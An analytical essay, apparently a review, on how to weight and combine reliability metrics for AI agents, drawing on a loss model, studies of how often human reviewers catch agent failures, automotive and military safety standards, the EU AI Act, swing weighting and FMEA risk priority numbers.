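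- A refund agent works unattended, with the original costs. Someone compares one request in ten with an identical one, and each mismatch costs 100.
- A brainstorming tool gets two attempts at each topic. The user discards bad ideas at no cost, and finding at least one useful idea is worth 5.

The table shows the loss avoided per task by a gain of 0.01 in each metric.

| Metric | Coding assistant | Refund agent | Brainstorming tool |
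|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt robustness | 0.055 | 0.493 | 0.023 |
| Fault robustness | 0.006 | 0.049 | 0.002 |
| Discrimination | 0.033 | 0 | 0 |
| Outcome consistency | 0 | 0.050 | −0.013 |

When the weights are rescaled to total 100%, the coding assistant's are 59% for prompt robustness, 35% for discrimination and 6% for fault robustness. The refund agent's are 83% for prompt robustness and about 8% each for fault robustness and outcome consistency. Discrimination has zero weight for the refund agent because nobody acts on its confidence. The Princeton score would still give a third of its weight to the Brier-based score, which doesn't affect this company's losses unless the agent can hand over tasks where its confidence is low.

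Rescaling also hides how much is at stake. A gain of 0.01 in prompt robustness is worth nine times as much for the refund agent as for the coding assistant, but the two percentages, 83% and 59%, look fairly similar. The brainstorming tool's negative figure means that outcome consistency should count against the agent, or at least not in its favour.

### The weights hold only near the current operating point

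In the first example, catching 90% of failures reduces the loss per task by 9.675, and making everything reversible reduces it by 9.95. These reductions add up to 19.625, more than the total loss of 10.95, because both measures mostly remove the same high-loss failures. Whichever measure is applied second therefore reduces the loss by much less.

For the same reason, weights that are correct for small changes can rank very different agents wrongly. Without oversight, the weights at the starting point are 109.5 for a lower failure rate and 199 for a higher reversible share. Suppose agent S fails on 2% of tasks and 90% of its failures are reversible, while agent T fails on 10% and 98% of its failures are reversible. The weights predict a loss of 12.14 for S and 4.98 for T. The full formula gives 4.18 for S and 4.98 for T, so S is better. The weights rank them wrongly because reversibility affects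 the loss less when an agent rarely fails.

A company that has estimated the costs should therefore put each candidate's figures into the full formula and compare the losses. Weights are still useful for choosing between similar agents or deciding what to improve next, but the company has to recalculate them whenever it changes its review process.

### Reviewers miss many failures

Many deployed agents have some human oversight. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in the MAP study of 86 deployed systems, 68% run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 74% rely mainly on people to evaluate the results. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 998,481 tool calls, each a single action such as running a command, by agents built on the company's models. About 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. This fell from 87% for the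 simplest goals to 67% for complex ones, where mistakes are probably harder to spot. Anthropic treats these percentages as upper bounds because the language model that classified the calls sometimes misclassified calls with no human involvement as having some.

None of these figures measures $d$, the share of failures that the people catch. Two recent experiments suggest that $d$ can be far below 90%.

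Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete Python tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning one that the supplied checks didn't detect. The instructions had warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants readily noticed defects that made the checks fail, but they fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking reviewers how sure they are won't reveal the problem. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, though these groups had only six and seven people. Tasks took 10.8 minutes on average when participants fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it, so a higher catch rate probably requires more review time.

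In the second experiment, reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent that asked them to approve commands one at a time. In each session, the experimenters replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The testers had no project of their own to lose, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic published the result to support replacing manual approval with its own automatic check. But the company also reports that real users approve 97% of permission requests and reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work, so people seem to consider a plan more carefully than one command in a long series.

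Putting these catch rates into the illustrative case, without the cost of review, shows how much depends on them:

| Share of failures caught | Loss per task |
|---|---|
| 90%, as assumed | 1.275 |
| 39%, silent coding defects | 6.71 |
| 13.6%, dangerous commands | 9.49 |
| 5%, dangerous commands late in a session | 10.41 |
| No oversight | 10.95 |

Neither experiment measured what a trained reviewer catches in familiar work, so a company shouldn't adopt these rates as its own. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that researchers have only begun to study how people oversee AI in real settings. Better tools may help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. In those studies, people missed small but important errors in a long record of the agent's actions, and a redesigned display helped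 them find errors faster.

The formula also treats the catch rate as independent of the failure rate, which is doubtful. In interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants described checking less once an agent had done well for a while. If the failure rate falls from 10% to 5%, but the catch rate drops from 90% to 80% because reviewers relax, the loss falls only from 1.275 to 1.175. If the catch rate drops to 75%, the loss rises to 1.44, even though the agent fails half as often.

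### Undo can fail

The reversible share is just as uncertain, and the loss is very sensitive to it. Without oversight, lowering the share from 95% to 94% raises the loss from 10.95 to 12.94.

Anthropic's study of deployed agents found that only 0.8% of tool calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This figure is not a sound estimate of $1 - r$, because it is a share of all calls, including the many that only read something, whereas $1 - r$ is a share of uncaught failures. The figure is also per call, and one task can involve many calls. If each call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, about 15% of tasks with 20 calls would include at least one irreversible call.

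Actions that look reversible may not be. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring the previous state exactly. That state must be fully recorded, whoever is undoing the action must already have the authority to restore it, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. A backup of a customer list meets the first condition, but it doesn't help if the agent has already emailed the list to someone.

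They also tested recovery on small artificial files. When another person had edited a file after the agent, restoring the saved copy brought back the original text but erased that person's work. Merging the versions worked if the edits were in separate paragraphs, but a person had to resolve overlapping edits. So the cost of undoing, $u$, tends to grow the longer a mistake goes unnoticed, because more work accumulates after it.

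Even experts may struggle to judge from a tool's description how reversible its effects are. Waghmare and Sufi drafted reversibility ratings for 536 tools, and one of them then reviewed a sample with AI assistance. Of the 148 resulting ratings, 75 matched the draft and 67 put the tool in a less reversible class. Part of the disagreement was over whether to count possible observers and over who could carry out the recovery. A company can settle these questions for its own systems by rehearsing the recovery, which is more informative than checking that an undo command exists.

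Reversibility also affects what kind of oversight works. Anthropic found that new users let its coding agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they were moving from approving actions to watching the work. That may be sensible for reversible actions, because stopping the agent late does only a little more harm. An interruption after an irreversible action is too late, so $d$ should include only the failures that reviewers catch before the damage happens.

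### Rare losses are hard to estimate

In the illustrative case, only 0.5% of tasks end in an uncaught, irreversible failure without oversight, but these tasks cause most of the loss. The customer-service part of the Princeton study had 26 tasks with five runs each, or 130 runs per agent. Even if all the runs were independent, a test of that size would have a 52% chance of showing no such failure. After 130 clean runs, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate would still be about 2.3%, so at 2,000 per failure, the loss could be as high as 46 per task. Lowering the limit to 0.5% would take about 600 clean runs, and repeated runs of the same tasks provide less evidence than the same number of runs on different tasks.

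The average cost $c$ is even harder to estimate. Suppose 99% of irreversible failures cost 1,000 and the other 1% cost 101,000. The average is again 2,000, but half of it comes from failures that happen once in 20,000 tasks. A company could run the agent for months without seeing one and conclude that $c$ is about 1,000. This is one reason to set a separate limit on catastrophic harm instead of relying on a weight.

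Pan, Hong and Xie point out that incident reports rarely include the number of tasks or tool calls behind them, so reports from elsewhere show what can go wrong but not how often. They recommend designing tests that make rare, severe failures more likely. A company testing a refund agent could include many cases with large amounts or ambiguous identities. It would then have to scale the results by how often such cases occur in practice.

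With inputs this uncertain, a company should calculate the weights for a range of plausible values. In the refund example, prompt robustness has ten times the weight of fault robustness at any value of $c$, because the cost of a failure multiplies both. The weight of outcome consistency depends instead on the separate cost of a mismatch. If people can't estimate the costs in numbers, they can grade the consequences by category, as safety engineers often do.

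### Should requirements rise with autonomy?

Rabanser and colleagues recommend stricter reliability requirements for more autonomous agents. They write that when a person reviews and approves the output, an inconsistent suggestion is "merely annoying, not dangerous", and they credit this for the wide adoption of coding assistants despite imperfect reliability. They call reliability a hard prerequisite when the agent's output is the final action.

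The loss model supports this and shows how steep the increase can be. If reviewers catch 90% of failures, the illustrative agent loses 1.275 per task when it fails on 10% of its tasks. An unattended agent would have to fail on fewer than 1.2% of tasks to lose as little. But if reviewers catch only 39% of failures, as in the experiment with silent coding defects, the reviewed agent loses as much as an unattended one that fails on 6.1% of tasks. A company that accepts a less reliable agent because a person checks its work should first measure how many failures that person catches, for example by planting some.

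Autonomy alone is also a poor guide to how much reliability an agent needs. The unattended agent whose failures are all reversible loses 1.00 per task, less than the agent with 90% oversight and a few irreversible failures. An agent that drafts files in a private folder overnight may need less reliability than a closely supervised one that makes payments.

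## Setting requirements by context in safety engineering and decision analysis

Few companies can estimate every figure in the loss model. Safety engineers have the same difficulty with cars, aircraft and weapons, so they usually grade the consequences and circumstances of a failure in a few broad categories, then look up the requirement in a table. Decision analysts, who help people choose between options that differ in several ways, get weights by asking them structured questions about trade-offs.

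### Integrity levels for cars

ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles, grades each hazard on three scales. Severity (S1 to S3) is how badly the hazard could injure people. Exposure (E1 to E4) is how often the vehicle is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm. Controllability (C0 to C3) is how hard it is for the driver or people nearby to avoid the harm, so a high number means they have little control. A table converts the three grades into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, from A (the least demanding) to D. Hazards that fall below A are rated QM, for quality management, which means the manufacturer's ordinary quality process is enough.

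The table in effect adds the grades, so a total of 10 gives level D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. In the standard's guidance, most steps in exposure and controllability represent roughly a tenfold change in probability, so adding the grades is a crude way of multiplying probabilities. The result is loosely similar to expected loss, but in orders of magnitude instead of money.

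*Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems* (Van Eikema Hommes, 2016) describes a driver leaving a highway on a tightly curved ramp with adaptive cruise control on. The front radar has a limited view, so the system may not slow down enough to avoid hitting the vehicle ahead. Severity is S3, the highest grade, and exposure is E2 because driving on exit ramps is fairly rare. The standard's examples rate the loss of a driver-assistance system C0 or C1, presumably because the driver can still brake. With C1 the sum is 6, so the hazard is rated QM.

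A potentially fatal hazard therefore needs no special safety work in this situation. Van Eikema Hommes doubts the controllability grade, because it is unclear what evidence supports it and because pilots have often had trouble sharing control with automation. If most drivers couldn't react in time, the grade would be C3, which would raise the sum to 8 and the level to B. However, the standard requires the manufacturer to use the worst level across all driving situations, so the same hazard could still end up above QM.

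Controllability is much like the share of an agent's failures that reviewers catch, and is just as easy to overestimate. A company might grade its agent as controllable because a person approves every command, but most testers in Anthropic's experiment let a dangerous command through. Van Eikema Hommes points out that measuring controllability takes extensive tests with people, and that manufacturers assign the level before they have settled the design details those tests would need. Without valid figures, she considers it most conservative to grade by severity alone, as the aviation software standard DO-178C does. Grading agents this way would be cautious but expensive, because a well-supervised agent would have to meet the same requirements as an unattended one.

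ISO 26262 also defines a hazard narrowly, as one caused by a malfunction. When NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, applied the standard to a system that keeps a car in its lane, the agency left out perception failures that didn't come from faulty electronics. Many agent failures are of this kind. For example, an agent with no broken parts can misread a reworded request.

### Software control categories in military systems

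The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, defines a hazard more broadly, as any condition that could lead to an accident. For hardware, it rates risk by combining severity with probability. For software, it replaces probability with a control category, which describes how much the software can do before someone or something else can intervene. It does this because the failure probability of a single software function is very hard to determine and can't be based on past data.

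Crossing the control category with severity gives a criticality index from 1 to 5, where 1 demands the most work:

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous: no chance of safe intervention | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous: independent safety mechanisms have time to intervene | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant: a separate controller must complete each command, with independent backups | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
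| 4. Influential: informs decisions, but nobody has to act on it to avoid an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The standard covers software that controls hardware, but the table is easy to apply by analogy. Suppose an agent maintains a company's main database, and a wrong deletion could cost $2 million. This loss is critical under the standard, which uses that class for losses from $1 million up to $10 million. If the agent's changes take effect at once, it is in category 1 and gets index 1, so the developers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. If every change waits for ten minutes, during which an independent check can cancel it, the agent moves to category 2 and index 2, and the developers no longer have to analyse the code.

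Requiring a person to approve each change isn't enough for category 3, which also needs redundant, independent protection against every hazardous condition the developers have identified.

Severity depends partly on reversibility, at least for environmental damage. Significant damage is catastrophic if it is irreversible and critical if it is reversible. For autonomous software, the index is 1 in both cases. For semi-autonomous software, it is 1 if the damage is irreversible and 2 if it is reversible. At this end of the severity scale, reversibility therefore reduces the required work only when something can also intervene.

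Van Eikema Hommes warns that less autonomy doesn't always mean less risk, since operators of semi-autonomous systems can lose track of which mode the system is in. NHTSA's study of lane-keeping lists badly coordinated handover between driver and system among its five main hazards. An agent that hands work back to a person can create the same problem if the person doesn't know what the agent has already done.

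Some of the required work is also hard to apply to language models. Nobody can yet predict what a model will do by inspecting its billions of parameters, so a code analysis would mostly cover the tools, permissions and software around the model. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that the department had amended the standard in 2023, that a technical group had since found 62 gaps, and that a new edition was possible.

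### Why these levels aren't weights

Both standards mostly determine how much evidence developers need. Van Eikema Hommes classifies them as process standards, which prescribe how to do the safety work, unlike the US federal vehicle standards, which set minimum performance. In ISO 26262, for example, the integrity level affects which reviews a manufacturer needs and how independent the reviewers must be. Exceptions include ISO 26262's metrics for random hardware failures and a US aviation target, cited by Rabanser and colleagues, of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

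A requirement for evidence is different from a weight. Suppose two companies care equally about an agent breaking a rule, but only one can undo the damage. That company may accept evidence that violations occur in fewer than 1% of tasks, while the other needs evidence that they occur in fewer than 0.1%. At 95% confidence, this takes about 300 independent runs without a violation for the 1% limit and about 3,000 for the 0.1% limit. A weighted average doesn't capture this difference, because a compliance score of 1.00 counts the same after 130 runs as after 3,000.

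Evidence can also become outdated. Pan and colleagues argue that a reliability claim applies only to the exact configuration tested. If the model, prompt or tool changes, evaluators need to retest whatever the change might affect, even if the weights stay the same.

MIL-STD-882E has a useful rule for missing evidence, under which an untested agent can't be assumed to be low-risk. If the developers haven't finished the work for index 1, they must record the software's contribution to risk as high. The programme manager must then either pay for the work or prepare a formal acceptance of a high risk.

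### What the EU AI Act says about reversibility and override

Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses that bring extra legal duties. Article 7 allows the European Commission to change this list, and Article 7(2) sets out what the Commission must consider when adding a use. In the software company INNOQ's online copy of the Act, point (d) covers how autonomously the system acts and whether a human can override its decisions or recommendations. In the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy, point (i) covers how easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome, given the technical means available. Other points include the system's purpose, how widely people use it, the harm it has already caused and its likely benefits.

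The one firm rule in point (i) is that an outcome that harms health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easy to reverse. If an agent wrongly cancels an operation and the patient's health suffers, the loss model could class the mistake as reversible by booking a new appointment, but the outcome would not count as easy to reverse under the Act.

Article 7(2) shows that EU lawmakers considered reversibility and human override relevant to risk, which supports the PREreview reviewer's choice of inputs. It doesn't assign weights to these criteria, provide a way to combine them, or set a minimum for any reliability metric. It is addressed to the Commission, which classifies types of use, not to companies choosing between agents. The criteria date from the original 2024 Act, which *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has since amended to simplify its implementation.

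### Swing weighting

Swing weighting can rank two agents that both meet the requirements, which the standards and the Act cannot do. The buyer weights each metric by how much they value moving it from its worst plausible value to its best, and doesn't need to put a price on every failure.

Suppose a company wants to buy an agent to process supplier invoices, and staff will review the invoices the agent is least confident about. The candidates' consistency ranges from 0.70 to 0.85, their predictability from 0.60 to 0.85 and their robustness from 0.90 to 0.96.

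1. The buyer imagines an agent with the worst value on all three dimensions.
2. The buyer picks the one dimension they would most like to raise to its best value. Here it is predictability, which gets 100 points.
3. The buyer ranks the other two improvements and rates them against the 100. Raising consistency from 0.70 to 0.85 gets 60 points, and raising robustness from 0.90 to 0.96 gets 40.
4. Dividing by the total of 200 gives weights of 50% for predictability, 30% for consistency and 20% for robustness.

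Each agent's scores then need rescaling, so that the worst value in the range is 0 and the best is 1:

$$V = \sum_i w_i v_i, \qquad v_i = \frac{x_i - x_i^{\text{worst}}}{x_i^{\text{best}} - x_i^{\text{worst}}} .$$

The table shows original and rescaled scores for two of the agents.

| | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swing weight | 30% | 50% | 20% | |
| Agent M | 0.82 → 0.80 | 0.65 → 0.20 | 0.96 → 1.00 | **0.54** |
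| Agent N | 0.73 → 0.20 | 0.79 → 0.76 | 0.92 → 0.33 | 0.51 |

M wins narrowly. If the buyer applied the same weights to the original scores without rescaling them, N would win by 0.80 to 0.76. On the original scale, the buyer's answers correspond to nominal weights of about 27% for consistency, 27% for predictability and 45% for robustness. Robustness has the smallest swing weight but the largest nominal weight, because its 40 points are spread over a range of only 0.06.

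The buyer can check the ratings by asking whether raising predictability from 0.60 to 0.75 is worth exactly as much to them as raising consistency from 0.70 to 0.85, since the ratings give each 60 points. If it isn't, they should change the ratings. The rescaling also assumes that equal steps within a range have equal value. If the first half of the predictability range matters more than the second, a curve should replace the straight line.

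A company that has cost estimates for some dimensions can use the loss avoided over each dimension's range as its rating, and ask people to rate only the other dimensions.

### Why the range matters

Asking "how important is robustness?" doesn't give a meaningful weight, because the answer depends on how much robustness varies among the agents being compared, which the question doesn't specify. On the Princeton leaderboard, robustness scores differ by up to 0.15 across all fifteen agents but by at most 0.03 among the six highest-ranked. If each point has the same value, moving from the lowest score to the highest is worth five times as much across all fifteen agents as among the top six.

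In the invoice example, suppose another agent with a robustness of only 0.66 joins the list. The range of robustness is now 0.30, five times as wide, so the full swing should be worth 200 points instead of 40. The weights become 28% for predictability, 17% for consistency and 56% for robustness, and M still beats N, by 0.74 to 0.73. But if the buyer keeps the weight for robustness at 20%, N wins by 0.61 to 0.54, even though the two agents and the buyer's preferences are the same as before. This happens because the same 20% is spread over a wider range, which makes each unit of robustness worth a fifth of what it was.

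Standardising has the same weakness. Swing weighting avoids it only if the buyer rates the swings again whenever the ranges change.

### When the scores may be added

An additive score assumes that the value of improving one metric doesn't depend on the level of the others. For choices under uncertainty, decision analysts call the exact condition additive independence, which they can test with a pair of gambles. Suppose consistency is fixed. In the "matched" gamble, the buyer has an even chance of getting an agent with the best values for both predictability and robustness, or one with the worst values for both. In the "mixed" gamble, the buyer has an even chance of getting an agent that is best on predictability and worst on robustness, or the reverse.

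The weighted sum rates both gambles the same, because each offers an even chance of the best value on each dimension. It therefore can't represent the preferences of a buyer who strictly prefers one of them. Many buyers would prefer the mixed gamble, to avoid the risk of an agent that fails on a strangely worded supplier invoice and then reports high confidence in the result.

If there is no uncertainty and there are at least three metrics, a weaker condition is enough, namely that the rate at which the buyer would trade any two metrics against each other doesn't depend on the values of the others. Both conditions concern the buyer's preferences, so correlations between metrics across agents can't show whether they hold.

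The company can rate the predictability swing twice, once with robustness at 0.90 and once at 0.96. If the rating drops from 100 to 95 points, adding the scores is a reasonable approximation. If it drops to 50, the company should add a term for the interaction between the two metrics or return to the full loss formula. A drop that large is plausible when the ranges are wide, because a more robust agent makes fewer mistakes that could be caught using its confidence scores.

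### An illustrative matrix

The matrix below is the kind the PREreview reviewer wanted, but it is only illustrative and based mostly on the loss model. In the left column, before the agent's actions take effect, reviewers check the cases where it is least confident. In the right column, the agent acts without review.

| | Reviewers check doubtful cases | Nobody checks beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to reverse | Minimum: none. Extra weight: discrimination | Minimum: none. Extra weight: prompt and fault robustness |
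| Reversible at a cost | Minimum: compliance. Extra weight: discrimination, trajectory consistency | Minimum: compliance, prompt robustness. Extra weight: fault robustness |
| Irreversible | Minimum: compliance, discrimination. Extra weight: prompt robustness, trajectory consistency | Minimum: compliance, harm severity, prompt and fault robustness. Extra weight: calibration and discrimination, if the agent can hand over tasks |

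The left column favours the metrics that help reviewers, and the right column those that prevent failures. The matrix leaves out the stakes, the reviewer's third feature, because they affect how high each minimum should be and how much testing it needs, as severity does in the military standard.

A company should choose the cell for each type of action, not for the agent as a whole. The invoice agent can read and draft freely with little risk, but a payment to a fraudster may be irreversible. Pan and colleagues recommend giving each agent a written operating procedure that lists its permitted tools, prohibited actions, conditions for stopping and actions that need human confirmation. They add that the procedure has to be built into permissions and independent checks that the agent can't waive. Payments could then stay in the left column even if the agent does everything else unattended. After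 ruling out the agents that miss a minimum, the company can use swing weights to rank the rest.

One objection is that a table like this makes value judgements look like engineering. Whether an error is "easy to reverse" depends on who is reversing it. A company can pay a wrongly rejected invoice a month later, but a small supplier may have missed its payroll by then. Choosing which metrics need a minimum also means judging whose losses count.

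All of this is true, but leaving out the table only hides the judgements, because equal weights involve judgements too. A written table lets other people see and dispute them. MIL-STD-882E puts a death in the same severity category as a loss of $10 million, which many readers will find objectionable, but they can challenge the figure because it is in print. The Department of Defense raised the dollar amounts in the 2012 edition. Programmes that want different definitions need formal approval, and a representative of the users must agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk.

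Recording a judgement doesn't justify it, however. The cruise control example records a controllability grade, but Van Eikema Hommes couldn't tell what evidence supported it. A company that puts its agent in the left column should therefore also record how many planted errors its reviewers caught and who decided that this was enough.

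## How the combining rule treats a serious weakness

A weighted average lets an agent make up for a serious weakness with strengths elsewhere. Suppose one agent scores 0.95 for consistency, 0.95 for robustness and 0.50 for predictability, while another scores 0.80 on all three. With equal weights, both average 0.80. The average doesn't show that the first agent's stated confidence is worse than no information, since always answering "50%" would score 0.75 for predictability.

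### How much a strength can offset

A combining rule allows compensation if a high score on one metric can offset a low score on another. The last column of the table shows how much compensation each rule allows, measured as the lowest score an agent can have on one metric and still reach 0.80 overall when its other two scores are perfect.

| Rule | (0.95, 0.95, 0.50) | (0.80, 0.80, 0.80) | Lowest third score |
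|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Geometric mean | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Minimum | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Threshold of 0.60 on each, then the mean | Rejected | 0.80 | 0.60 |

In an arithmetic mean, the weights set a constant trade-off between metrics, so a drop in predictability from 0.50 to 0.40 lowers the score by the same amount as a drop from 0.90 to 0.80.

The geometric mean multiplies the scores, each raised to the power of its weight: $G = \prod_i x_i^{w_i}$. A small gain on metric $i$ is then worth

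$$\frac{w_i}{w_j}\cdot\frac{x_j}{x_i}$$

times as much as the same gain on metric $j$, so the exchange rate shifts in favour of whichever score is lower. For the first agent, 0.01 of predictability is worth 0.019 of consistency. This is still quite forgiving. If the agent raised its predictability from 0.50 to only 0.57, its geometric mean would match the second agent's.

Geometric means also need a meaningful zero. A discrimination score of 0.5 is no better than chance, so a designer might reasonably rescale the metric to make chance equal 0. This only changes the metric's weight in an arithmetic mean, but in a geometric mean it would give every agent at chance an overall score of 0, however well the agent did on the other metrics.

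If the combined score is the minimum of the dimension scores, a high score can't make up for a low one, but only the lowest score counts. An agent with 0.50 on all three dimensions would tie with the first agent, whose lowest score is also 0.50. On the Princeton leaderboard, robustness is never the lowest of an agent's three dimension scores, so it would not affect a ranking by minimum.

Compensation is appropriate where the losses from two weaknesses simply add up, because a company should then accept more of one in return for enough less of the other. It is wrong when one weakness makes the agent unusable. For example, a hospital that relies on stated confidence to decide which cases a doctor reviews can't use the first agent, even if that agent is perfectly consistent.

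### Why the Princeton score leaves safety out

Suppose an agent causes maximal harm in 1% of its tasks and none in the rest. Its safety score is $1 - 0.01 \times 1 = 0.99$. If its other three dimension scores are each 0.80 and the overall score averages all four, it gets 0.8475, while a perfectly safe agent with the same other scores gets 0.85. A leaderboard with two decimals would show 0.85 for both. The dangerous agent could match the safe agent's overall score exactly by raising its consistency from 0.80 to 0.81.

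This is why Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score and treat it as a hard constraint. Princeton University's methodology page gives another reason, that safety is about broken rules and is therefore "qualitatively different" from the reliability of task performance. This reason is weaker, since consistency and predictability are also quite different from each other, yet the framework averages them.

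The problem lies in the scale of the safety score, so a different combining rule wouldn't solve it. The geometric means of the two agents are 0.844 and 0.846, and the minimum is 0.80 for both, because the dangerous agent's safety score of 0.99 is its highest score. Rabanser and colleagues cite SIL 4, the strictest safety integrity level for industrial systems, which requires a probability of dangerous failure below one in 100,000. An agent that caused maximal harm at that rate would have a safety score of 0.99999, only about 0.01 higher than an agent that did so a thousand times as often.

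Giving safety a very large weight could correct one comparison but would distort others. Safety would need about 95% of the weight for the 1% of disasters to cancel a lead of 0.20 on the other three dimensions. Those dimensions would then have little effect on the score, and small differences in minor violations would decide most rankings.

Leaving safety out also has a drawback, because anyone who reads only the overall score learns nothing about harm. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that the score "does not capture the full picture" and plan to look for a principled way to include safety. Until then, the hard constraint needs a numerical threshold. They write that they treat "any deterioration" in safety as breaking this constraint, but taken literally, that would fail an agent for one extra violation, which could easily happen by chance.

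### What the safety score itself hides

The safety score uses the product of violation frequency and severity, with low, medium and high severity counted as 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Four tasks with a low-severity violation therefore lower an agent's score as much as one task with a high-severity violation. If the language model that judges the tasks rated misplacing a file as low severity and permanently deleting a shared drive as high, misplacing a file in four tasks would lower the score as much as deleting a drive in one.

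Rabanser and colleagues trace the formula to *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981), but that paper calls the definition of risk as "probability times consequence" misleading because that definition equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. Kaplan and Garrick define risk as a list of everything that could go wrong, with a probability and a consequence for each item. From this list they draw a curve that shows, for each level of damage, the probability of at least that much. They regard the whole curve as the risk, and the product of probability and consequence gives only its mean.

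Three hypothetical agents illustrate the difference. The middle columns show their risk curves, and the last column uses weights of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 instead of the framework's severity weights.

| Agent | Low or worse | Medium or worse | High | Safety score | With tenfold steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0.99 | 0.9996 |
| V | 2% | 2% | 0% | 0.99 | 0.998 |
| W | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0.99 | 0.99 |

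Steeper weights separate the agents, but all three scores are still close to 1, and no set of three weights can distinguish harms within the top category. A wrong charge of a few hundred dollars and the loss of a whole customer database could both count as 1. The score also uses only the worst violation in each task, so an agent loses as many points for deleting one database as for deleting five in the same task. Pan and colleagues propose the same formula as a simple measure of an agent's risk. But a mean describes a heavy-tailed distribution badly, and they note that severity is commonly heavy-tailed, with mostly benign failures and a few catastrophic ones.

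The list of constraints also has gaps. In the customer-service tests, the judge looked for four kinds of violation: unauthorised changes, wrong amounts, skipped identity checks and circumvented policies. A harm that fits none of these leaves the safety score at 1. Kaplan and Garrick discuss a similar complaint about a nuclear reactor study, whose critics feared accidents that nobody had thought to list. They suggest adding a category for all other accidents and estimating its probability from the available evidence, including the fact that no such accident has happened yet.

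The framework's use of a mean is reasonable when harms are small and frequent enough to average out. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* notes that Kaplan and Garrick's definition allows various measures of risk, so a mean can be used alongside others. *Risk analysis and management. Basic concepts and principles* adds the condition that the expected loss should be close to the actual loss. That may hold for a large retailer whose agent sometimes refunds a few dollars too much, but not for a small firm that one deleted database could ruin. Rabanser and colleagues also break down the customer-service violations by severity, which gives readers most of what they need to draw the curve.

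The separate harm severity metric is a poor safeguard because it averages only over tasks with a violation. Suppose an agent has low-severity violations in 4% of tasks and high-severity ones in another 1%. Its average severity is 0.4, so its harm severity score is 0.6. If its developers eliminate all the low-severity violations, the average severity rises to 1 and the score falls to 0, although the agent has become safer. A company that required a minimum harm severity score would reject the improved version. Limiting how often high-severity violations happen avoids this problem.

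### The risk priority number

Car manufacturers multiplied ratings in a similar way for decades. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the ways a product or process can fail and decide which to fix first. They rate each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence (how often it happens) and detection. A detection rating of 10 means that the company's checks are very unlikely to catch the failure. Multiplying the three ratings gives the risk priority number (RPN), which runs from 1 to 1,000.

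*Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022) compares a failure rated 10 for severity, 6 for occurrence and 2 for detection with one rated 2, 6 and 10. The first threatens lives but the company's checks are excellent, while the second is almost unnoticeable and the checks are very poor or absent. Both have an RPN of 120, the product of the three ratings. High ratings are bad on these scales, so multiplying lets a good rating offset a bad one more than adding would, because a low number sharply reduces a product. A failure rated 6 on all three scales gets 216, even though its ratings also add up to 18.

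In *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, Wheeler (2011) found that the 1,000 possible combinations of ratings produce only 120 different risk priority numbers (RPNs). Fifteen combinations have an RPN of 360, which is higher than the RPNs of 862 others. One of the fifteen describes a hazard that occurs without warning in about one vehicle in three and that designers have a moderately high chance of catching. Another describes an equally common flaw in fit and finish that nobody can detect at the design stage.

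Wheeler's main objection is that the ratings are ordinal, so they give an order but no distances. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 5, but not necessarily twice as bad. If the rating tables had labelled the worst severity 20 instead of 10, the order of the categories would be the same, but Barsalou's first failure would have an RPN of 240 and rank well above the second. *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005) makes the same criticism and also faults the method for gaps in the scale and for giving identical values to very different failures.

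The Princeton safety score has a milder version of this problem. Its violation rate is a frequency, so the framework can legitimately multiply it. But "low", "medium" and "high" are ordered labels, and the designers chose their values of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.

In 2019, the American and German car industry associations published a joint FMEA handbook that replaced the RPN with action priority tables (AIAG, 2019; VDA QMC, *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, 2023). The tables assign each of the 1,000 combinations a high, medium or low priority, giving most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection (Gray, *AIAG & VDA FMEA Handbook*, 2019). Barsalou's first failure gets a high priority and the second a low one. When a failure gets a high priority, the team must either improve the design or process, or document why the existing controls are enough.

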